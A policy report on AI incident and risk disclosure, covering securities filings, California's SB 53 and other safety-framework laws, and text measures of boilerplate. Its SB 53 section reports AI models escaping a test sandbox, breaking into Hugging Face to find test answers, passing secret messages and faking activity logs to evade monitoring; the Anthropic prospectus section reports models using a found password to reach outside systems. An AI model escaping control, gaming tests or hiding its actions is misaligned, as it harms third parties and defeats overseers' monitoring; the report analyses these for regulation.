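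The 98% figure also doesn't describe AI incidents in general, because the database misses failures that never reached the press, and nobody knows how often companies disclose those. The exclusions also show how much securities law leaves out. Of the 591 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla could attribute to a company whose status they knew, 243 (41%) involved private companies. The study does show that an investor who read only the filings would learn very little about which AI systems had already gone wrong.

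### The cyber rule and a proposed AI version

The nearest thing to an incident rule in American securities law is the one for cybersecurity. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required a company to describe a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company that discovers a break-in on Monday 2 March and decides on Friday 20 March that it is material has until Thursday 26 March to disclose it, more than three weeks after the discovery. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the rule sets no number of days. A companion rule, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, requires an annual description of how the company manages cyber risks and who oversees them.

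A dedicated disclosure item can produce too many reports as well as too few. In the early filings under Item 1.05, many companies reported incidents before deciding whether they were material, presumably because a late filing seemed riskier than an unnecessary one. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01 instead, a voluntary category for other events, so that investors could take an Item 1.05 filing as a sign of a serious incident.

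Strauss and his colleagues think the cyber rule, combined with strong enforcement, has worked. They write that companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable form, and appear to devote more resources to the problem. They do not compare these companies with similar ones the rule doesn't cover, so their assessment is weaker evidence than the mining and carbon studies.

They propose a similar 8-K item for AI. To see how companies use the form now, they collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results. They used a language model to classify the tone of the filings that had enough text, and it labelled 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. The biggest companies made few of these filings, with 14 from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft in almost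 three years.

Under the proposed item, a company would report any change or failure in an AI system that had a "meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage, an error that requires the company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. In a new section of the annual 10-K, the company would describe its testing, oversight and reliance on outside suppliers.

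This would give investors one place to look and make it harder for companies to announce AI partnerships on an 8-K while leaving out AI failures. But the item would still cover only material events, so it would probably have missed most of the 300 incidents absent from the filings. Nearly all of the examples also concern harm to the company's own business rather than to third parties.

Chincholikar and Chawla point out another difficulty in copying the cyber rule. A break-in usually has a recognisable boundary and a victim who knows it happened, but harm from AI can be spread thinly over many people. The developer, the business using the model and the platform hosting it may also each regard the incident as somebody else's responsibility. An AI item would have to state which of them reports, because otherwise some incidents might be reported three times and others not at all.

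### A test of California's threshold

A threshold based on public harm can also exclude a serious event, as the Hugging Face intrusion shows. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, when the models escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular repository of open-source AI tools, apparently looking for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

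SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
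4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour during an evaluation designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Nobody appears to have been hurt, which rules out the first and third. The second comes closer, because the intrusion was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and also involved a model evading its developer's control, and the law lists both as catastrophic risks. But the law also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage, and nobody has reported harm on that scale.

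The fourth is harder to dismiss. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so its evaluation falls outside that exclusion, although KQED writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. According to Mission Local, researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, later found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much like deceiving the developer to avoid its monitoring. Whether it also showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, which the developer makes first under the statute.

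Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". The nonprofits published their report later that month, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair defence of having some threshold, though models escaping their developer's control and attacking a stranger is hardly an ordinary cybersecurity incident. (California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over it, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports.)

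A report under SB 53 would not have informed the public directly anyway. Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. The statute exempts the reports from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. The first total may well be zero because the threshold for reporting is so high.

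OpenAI disclosed the intrusion voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents. But Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not made public. If disclosure is optional, outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents there have been.

### The amendments OpenAI requested

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger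 cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

OpenAI's request for stricter rules may be partly self-interested. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports one expert's view that costly new requirements could help OpenAI keep its lead over competitors. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a stricter law could impose the same costs on its rivals. The amendment may still be worthwhile, since equal costs would also weaken the competitive pressure to skip safeguards.

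The new definition is better than the existing law because the word "could" means an event can count even if nobody is injured. It is worse because it covers only break-ins at other organisations. KQED notes that in the same week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the company reported that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The new definition would not include that escape unless the model could also have got past somebody's security and exposed their secrets.

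The table shows how several tests would have applied to the intrusion if OpenAI had been a listed company. The last row uses the broad description of dangerous incidents from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026).

| Test | What it covers | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| SEC cyber rule | Material incidents involving the company's own information systems | Only if OpenAI judged it material |
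| AI item proposed by Strauss and colleagues | AI events with a meaningful effect on the business | Probably, once the cost and delays were clear |
| SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic damage or certain deception | No, according to the state |
| OpenAI's amendment | Conduct that could breach a third party's security and confidentiality | Yes |
| Wei and Heim | Events that did or could have caused harm | Yes |

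Wei and Heim's wording is too broad to serve as a legal threshold by itself, because almost any chatbot error could have harmed someone. But it includes near misses, which a useful rule needs to cover. Catastrophes are too rare for yearly counts to show a trend, but escapes from test environments may be common enough. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

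Exempting evaluations makes sense because developers try to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and having to report every success would give them a reason to write easier tests. A rule could keep the exemption for effects that stayed inside the test environment but require developers to report anything that reached an outside system, even if no one was hurt. Such a rule would have covered both the Hugging Face intrusion and the GitHub post, without requiring OpenAI to decide whether either had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

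Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the annual review that the statute requires covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, so the legislature would probably have to pass a new law to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

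## Telling substantive disclosure from boilerplate

Once a rule covers a developer and its risks, somebody has to judge whether the resulting text is informative. Researchers have built several tools that help automate this, besides ClimateBERT, which classifies climate promises as specific or vague. Each tool detects a different fault, and a company that knows how a tool works can usually score well on it without disclosing more.

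### Comparing a filing with last year's

A simple test for boilerplate is whether a company has changed its text since the previous year. A program counts how often each word appears in the two versions and calculates their cosine similarity. The result is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. If *a* and *b* are a word's counts last year and this year, and Σ means adding up over all the words, then:

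similarity = Σ(a × b) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²)

Suppose a company wrote "AI may harm our business" last year and "AI may harm our customers and our business" this year.

| Word | Last year (a) | This year (b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| may | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| our | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| customers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| and | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 6, and the squared counts add up to 5 for last year and 10 for this year. The similarity is 6 ÷ (√5 × √10), or about 0.85.

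The similarity score doesn't measure meaning. "AI may not harm our business" has a similarity of 0.91 to last year's sentence, although it makes the opposite claim. In a section of 20,000 words, changing one "may harm" to "harmed" barely affects the score, but it could be the most important edit of the year. A reviewer can use similarity to choose which filings to read, but then has to read the changed sentences.

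*Lazy Prices*, a 2020 paper by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, applied this measure and three similar ones to American annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their text the most went on to have lower profits and more bankruptcies. An investor who bet against them and bought shares in the companies that changed the least would have earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month more than ordinary risk explains. The largest gains came from changes to the risk factors.

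Share prices did not react when the filings came out, so investors seem to have missed the changes until they learned the bad news from other sources. Companies did put real news in their risk factors, which is encouraging for anyone relying on disclosure, but even professional traders apparently did not compare one year's text with the last.

High similarity to the previous filing does not prove that a text is boilerplate, because a good description of an unchanged risk should stay the same. Such similarity is more suspicious in an AI developer's filing, because the developer may have replaced its main product several times since the last one.

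### Counting specific details

Another approach looks for the details that boilerplate lacks. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, a 2016 paper, Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu used software that recognises "named entities", meaning names of people, places and organisations, as well as dates, times, percentages and sums of money. They defined specificity as:

specificity = named entities ÷ total words

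"The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures" (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that the market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and that analysts were better able to assess the risks of those companies. The result is plausible, but it is a correlation. A company with more news will tend to write more specifically, with more names and numbers, and investors would react to the news however the company phrased it.

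The measure works well on boilerplate. The stock sentence "Our use of artificial intelligence may expose us to operational, legal and reputational risks that could adversely affect our business" has no named entities in its 20 words, so its specificity is zero.

The specificity measure works less well on good text. Suppose a developer writes, "In March our agent followed hidden instructions in 4 of 200 tests, so we now confine it to an isolated machine." The only named entity in these 21 words is "March", so the specificity is about 5%. The software doesn't count "4 of 200" because it is neither a percentage nor a sum of money. The sentence "In 2025 we discussed AI with Microsoft, Google and Amazon in London and Paris" contains no information about risk, but it scores 43% because it has six named entities in 14 words.

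### Longer, more repetitive and still informative

John Campbell and four co-authors published the standard defence of risk factors in 2014, in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*. They studied the first years after the SEC made companies put risk factors in annual reports, and counted words associated with different kinds of risk, such as lawsuits or debt. Riskier companies wrote more, and they wrote most about the kinds of risk they faced. Investors also considered the disclosures when judging how risky the shares were.

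The standard complaint has equally good evidence. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that 10-Ks became longer, more repetitive, less specific and harder to read between 1996 and 2013. An algorithm sorted the text into 150 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. Only three topics accounted for virtually all the growth in length: fair value accounting, internal controls and risk factors.

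Both can be right, because Dyer and his co-authors described how the typical report changed over time, while Campbell's team compared companies with one another. If every company adds ten pages of padding, the riskier ones may still write more than the safer ones, so a reader can still learn something by comparing them. The useful part of a long section may be a few sentences that are new this year or that no competitor's report includes. Padding makes those sentences harder to find, which may be one reason investors missed them in *Lazy Prices*.

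Campbell's result also argues against rewarding developers for writing a lot about risk, because a longer disclosure, if it indicates anything, indicates that the company is riskier.

### Whether letters from the SEC help

SEC staff review companies' filings and can send a comment letter asking for changes, such as replacing a generic warning with one about the company's own business. The SEC later publishes the letters and the replies. A comment letter costs far less than a lawsuit and does not require a new rule.

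The best evidence on risk factors concerns companies that did not receive an SEC comment letter. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Wu Tucker, 2018) found that these companies changed their risk factors more the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of their industry's leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the industry leader, their risk factors also became more specific to the company. If AI developers behaved the same way, a published letter to one might improve the others' filings, and there are few enough developers for each to follow what the SEC tells the rest.

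The record on cybersecurity is less encouraging. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) summarises research showing that companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance, but that scholars still disagree about whether the disclosures improved. In a letter, the staff can only ask a company to describe what it knows. If a developer has never measured how often its agent fails, they can get more careful wording from it, but not a failure rate.

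### AI risk in American annual reports

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 American companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. For 2024, 26% mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Many companies therefore seem to treat AI as something that might affect them rather than something they sell or rely on.

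Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read 444 AI risk sentences from 50 companies' reports for 2024, because a keyword count cannot show what companies wrote. The companies were the ten largest listed American technology firms, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time but did not mention it in their business description. Two researchers independently labelled the risk in each sentence as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, and could choose more than one label.

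They agreed on between 82% and 95.5% of sentences, depending on the label. Raw agreement can mislead, though, because two people who say "no" to almost everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their agreement was highest on reputational risk, at 95.5%. But because few sentences concerned reputation, the two would have agreed on about 82% by chance, judging from the published figures. Kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.955 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.75, lower than the 0.80 for legal risks and 0.82 for societal ones. It was lowest for competitive risks, at 0.60, so results for that category are less reliable.

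Companies wrote most about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, and next most about competition. The societal risks they mentioned were mainly cyberattacks, fraud and breaches of privacy. None of the 50 companies disclosed anything about dangerous AI capabilities, job losses across society or harm to the environment. The sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which were all developing advanced models at the time. The big technology companies also tended to blame others for societal risks. Meta, for instance, warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" how third parties use AI.

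Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that companies in all three groups rely on broad boilerplate. They acknowledge that they had no systematic way to measure it, so the conclusion rests on their impression from reading the sentences rather than on a count.

### Grading British reports with a language model

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried to count substantive AI risk disclosures. They collected 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to find and grade each passage about AI. The lowest grade for a passage about risk was boilerplate, for example "AI poses risks to our business that we continue to monitor." A moderate passage named a kind of risk or explained how harm could occur, but gave no concrete response. A substantive passage also had to include a tangible response, such as a specific action,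 a budget or a deadline.

In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020. Of the reports that mentioned it, about one in ten earned the top grade (4.3% of all reports), 78.5% were moderate, and 11% were boilerplate. Most British companies that mention AI risk can name one that plausibly applies to them, so the usual complaint that AI disclosures could belong to any company is slightly inaccurate. These companies leave out what they have done about the risk.

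The share of AI risk disclosures that are substantive has stayed near 10% since 2023, while the number of disclosures has risen sharply. Jaworski and Sutton suggest several possible reasons for the vagueness, including fear of lawsuits and the immaturity of companies' own AI controls. If immaturity were the main reason, the share should rise as companies gain experience, and so far it hasn't. But many companies disclose for the first time each year, and their text may start out vague, which could hide improvement among more experienced companies. Tracking the same companies over time would show whether their disclosures improve.

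Past harm rarely appears in the reports. The model flagged it in seven of the 9,821, and when Jaworski and Sutton read those passages, they found real AI-caused incidents in only four. Similarly, few of the 307 incidents in the American study were recognisable in securities filings.

Anyone who uses a language model as a grader has to check it against people. The two usual measures are precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the real cases that it finds:

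precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with human labels on 474 passages, 101 of which concerned AI risk. They report a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.82, which implies that the model found about 98 of the 101 and wrongly flagged about 22 others. Because it wrongly flagged more passages than it missed, the true share of reports that mention AI risk may be somewhat below 41.2%.

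One person produced the human labels for this check and then reviewed every disagreement while able to see the model's answer, which may have biased the labels towards the model's answers. The passages checked came from only 15 companies, all large, although the full collection includes many small ones.

More importantly, the check covered whether a passage concerns AI risk, not whether the model graded it correctly. Grading errors matter because substantive disclosures are rare. The model gave the top grade to 67 of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk. If it found every substantive report but also gave the top grade to 5% of the rest, about 30 of those 67 would be mistakes.

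An error in the other direction is also likely, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the grade that most of its passages received, or the higher grade if there was a tie. A report with five moderate passages and two excellent ones counts as moderate, so the share of reports with at least one substantive passage could be well above 4.3%. A regulator that copied this method would also give companies a reason to delete their moderate passages, which would raise their grade without adding any information.

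### Risk sections drafted by AI

Companies can now use AI to write their risk disclosures. *When AI writes risk*, by one of the study's researchers at the Spanish business school Esade, summarises an analysis of more than 5 million sentences from American companies' risk factors between 2019 and 2024. The number of AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Sections with more of them were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Investors traded less on these sections, and share prices took longer to adjust.

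There is some reason to doubt the 38% rise. A percentage rise needs a starting level above zero, so the detector must have flagged some sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed, when very few companies can have drafted risk factors with generative AI. Most of those sentences must have been written by people, plausibly securities lawyers, whose style resembled a machine's. If the detector partly measures formulaic writing, it is not surprising that the text it flags is standardised. Companies with nothing new to report might also be the most likely to leave the drafting to a chatbot, in which case the lack of news would explain both the AI text and the weak market reaction.

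AI drafting weakens every test described so far. A chatbot can reword last year's section to lower its cosine similarity without changing the content, and add dates and place names to raise its specificity score. A company could also give the chatbot Jaworski and Sutton's published grading instructions and ask for a paragraph that earns the top grade. The easiest way to write one would be to invent controls, and readers couldn't detect this from the text alone.

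Investors can also use a language model to compare a filing with the previous one, sentence by sentence, within minutes of publication. *Lazy Prices* found that investors overlooked changes between filings, but such changes should be much harder to overlook now.

### The Anthropic and SpaceX prospectuses

The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages are risk factors, according to Associated Press' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages in its own *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published in May, and those pages also had to cover its rockets and satellites. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports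 that Anthropic's risk factors have 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but that Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, although its products don't threaten human extinction.

The table applies Jaworski and Sutton's grades to statements from both filings.

| Statement | Explains how harm could occur | Concrete response | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if misused or highly autonomous | In outline | No | Moderate |
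| Anthropic: its safeguards "are incomplete" and have been circumvented | In outline | Unspecified safeguards | Moderate |
| Anthropic: its models do a growing share of its safety research and have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Anthropic: four models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests, one of them with a password it had found | Yes | No | Moderate |
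| SpaceX: the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok, which have fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation | Yes | No | Moderate |
| SpaceX: it has set aside $530m for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about sexualised images made by Grok | Yes | Money for lawsuits | Arguably substantive |

The first two quotations come from ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), and the third comes from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Mills reports the break-ins. The SpaceX rows are based on *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Some grades might rise with more context, because Jaworski and Sutton's model also uses the two paragraphs before and after each mention of AI, so it would count a control described there.

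Even so, the grades are unsatisfactory, because Anthropic's sentence about existential risk gets the same grade as the account of the four models. Any developer of advanced AI could copy the sentence unchanged, so it is boilerplate among those companies, even though a company in another industry could not use it. The account is specific to one company because it describes real events, including one in which a model collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. The only statement that could arguably get a higher grade concerns money for lawsuits, which does not protect anyone from Grok.

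The scale combines how well a company explains a danger with what it has done about it, so a developer that admits it has no good answer can never score above moderate, however much readers learn from the admission. A reviewer of developers' filings would do better to grade the explanation and the response separately, and to record whether the company reports something that happened or only something that might happen.

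Grading the text of a disclosure can't account for what the company leaves out. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that four days after SpaceX listed, a shareholder group complained to the SEC that the company had not mentioned that xAI's co-founders left after the takeover. The group could spot the omission because it already knew about the departures, but readers can't spot the omission of a failed safety test that only the developer knows about.

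SpaceX did report some awkward facts. It wrote in a draft filing, quoted in Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), that agencies around the world were "actively investigating and making inquiries" and that it might lose access to some markets as a result. Those investigations directly threatened its business, so the ordinary materiality standard was enough to bring them into the filing.

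### Whether candour means safety

Mills called Anthropic's filing "an unusually candid warning". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The company writes that "concerns have been raised" within the organisation and by others. The two judged the filing against different standards. It is startling compared with other prospectuses, but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere. Nolan notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

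Even if the filing is as candid as Mills thinks, its candour is evidence of safer conduct only if careful developers find it easier to be candid than careless ones do. A general warning is equally easy for both to write. Careless developers may even have more need of the legal protection it gives, which would fit Campbell's finding that riskier companies write more about risk. Warnings about a technology's terrible power can also work as advertising for it.

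However, Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If so, candour creates legal risk, and a company that accepts this risk voluntarily might also be willing to pay for safeguards. This argument works best for admissions about past events, such as Anthropic's models breaking into other organisations' systems, because a plaintiff can use them far more easily than a remark about humanity's future. But Anthropic had already disclosed these break-ins, so leaving them out of the prospectus could have been riskier than including them.

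Some candid disclosures concern the incentives that make people doubt developers' safety claims. Anthropic writes that its success depends on building the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors who read this learn of the conflict between speed and safety, but the sentence does not commit Anthropic to slowing down when the conflict arises. It could also help the company defend itself later if it did not slow down.

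Chakravorti's main criticism is that the filing treats every harm as a possible cost to Anthropic and leaves out the harm to others. He finds one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He found the gaps using a register of AI harms that he created, so he has an interest in showing that it is needed. Still, the gaps are what one would expect in a document written for investors.

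The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how safely Anthropic behaves. Its reports of specific events are more useful than its warnings because readers can follow them up. When Anthropic publishes its first annual report, due in 2027, anyone can check whether the company has updated the number of models that broke into outside systems and described what it changed afterward, or has repeated the paragraph from the prospectus.

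## Requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them

Warning investors about a danger does not commit a company to doing anything about it. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and penalising them if they act differently. New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar duties. But each developer still decides most of what it promises, and Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their more ambitious promises in separate documents.

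### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The law's heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500m.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

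The statute sets no minimum standard for any of the ten topics. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" them. Consider two invented commitments on outside testing:

> Outside experts will have at least 30 days to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen.

> We use outside experts where appropriate.

A law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them creates a risk for developers that make precise promises and very little for those that make vague ones. If one developer promises experts more than 20 days to test a model and another promises testing "where appropriate", both frameworks address testing. But the first developer would break the law by giving the experts 20 days, while the second could give them none and argue that testing was not appropriate.

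The 30-day window for publishing changes could also be a weakness. A developer might drop a commitment on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that would have breached it, and publish its reasons on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the version on the company's website still applied when the model was released, but the statute does not make clear whether it would.

A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. None of these items concerns safety testing. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and other steps they took under the framework.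 Developers can meet the requirement by publishing this information in a system card.

Release means making the model available to someone outside the company, so a model used only by the developer's staff needs no public report. Instead, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

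A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why, so readers will usually know that something is missing.

The law forbids all the developers it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

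A large developer can be fined up to $1m per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500m, $1m is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller developers are not liable, so one that lied about catastrophic risk would face no fine under SB 53. The statute gives no method for counting violations, so it is unclear whether skipping the same test on five models would be one violation or five.

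Outsiders would struggle to discover most of these violations without help from employees. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, tell them each month what the company has done in response, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

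### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version copies most of California's text. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

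The Illinois governor signed a third law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the first to make large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Some duties begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements take effect a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

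The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. The safety and security chapter of its code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show another way that it complies with the act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU act and code |
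|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, or designation by regulators |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Outside checks | Disclose any use | Disclose any use | Annual audit | Evaluation required, with exceptions |
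| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois also copy California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that put someone in imminent danger.

New York's version differs from California's in ways the table does not show. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics. A court might find that "we use outside experts where appropriate" fails this test even if it would pass in California. New York also created an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules, including reporting requirements, so it can respond to vague frameworks without waiting for the legislature. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts and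 pay its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, although the statement does not cover safety.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the European rules cover more models, risks and types of harm than any American state law. They also have the only penalty that is large for a successful developer. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600m for a company with a turnover of $20bn, which is 200 times New York's $3m maximum for a repeated violation.

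### What changed when the law took effect

Publishing a safety framework was already normal before any of these laws applied. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with voluntary policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The first of these policies dates from September 2023. In the text of SB 53, available in AGORA, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had made publication an industry practice, but complained that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

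Counting frameworks before and after January 2026 would therefore show almost no effect among the biggest American companies. Many also already published system cards, so the transparency report may have required little new work. The larger change was legal, because before 2026 a developer could withdraw or ignore its policy and risk only bad publicity.

Public records do not show exactly which models the law covers, because developers do not have to state in their transparency reports how much computing power they used. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the threshold in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. Anthropic had none on the list but has published a framework to comply with the law.

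### Two sets of promises

Anthropic published its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It also describes how Anthropic grades models, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Much of this developed from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy the company had followed since 2023. Anthropic kept that policy as a separate document, to express what it considers best practice even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. (At first, readers could view the legal framework online but not easily download it or copy its text, an odd choice for a document meant to inform the public.)

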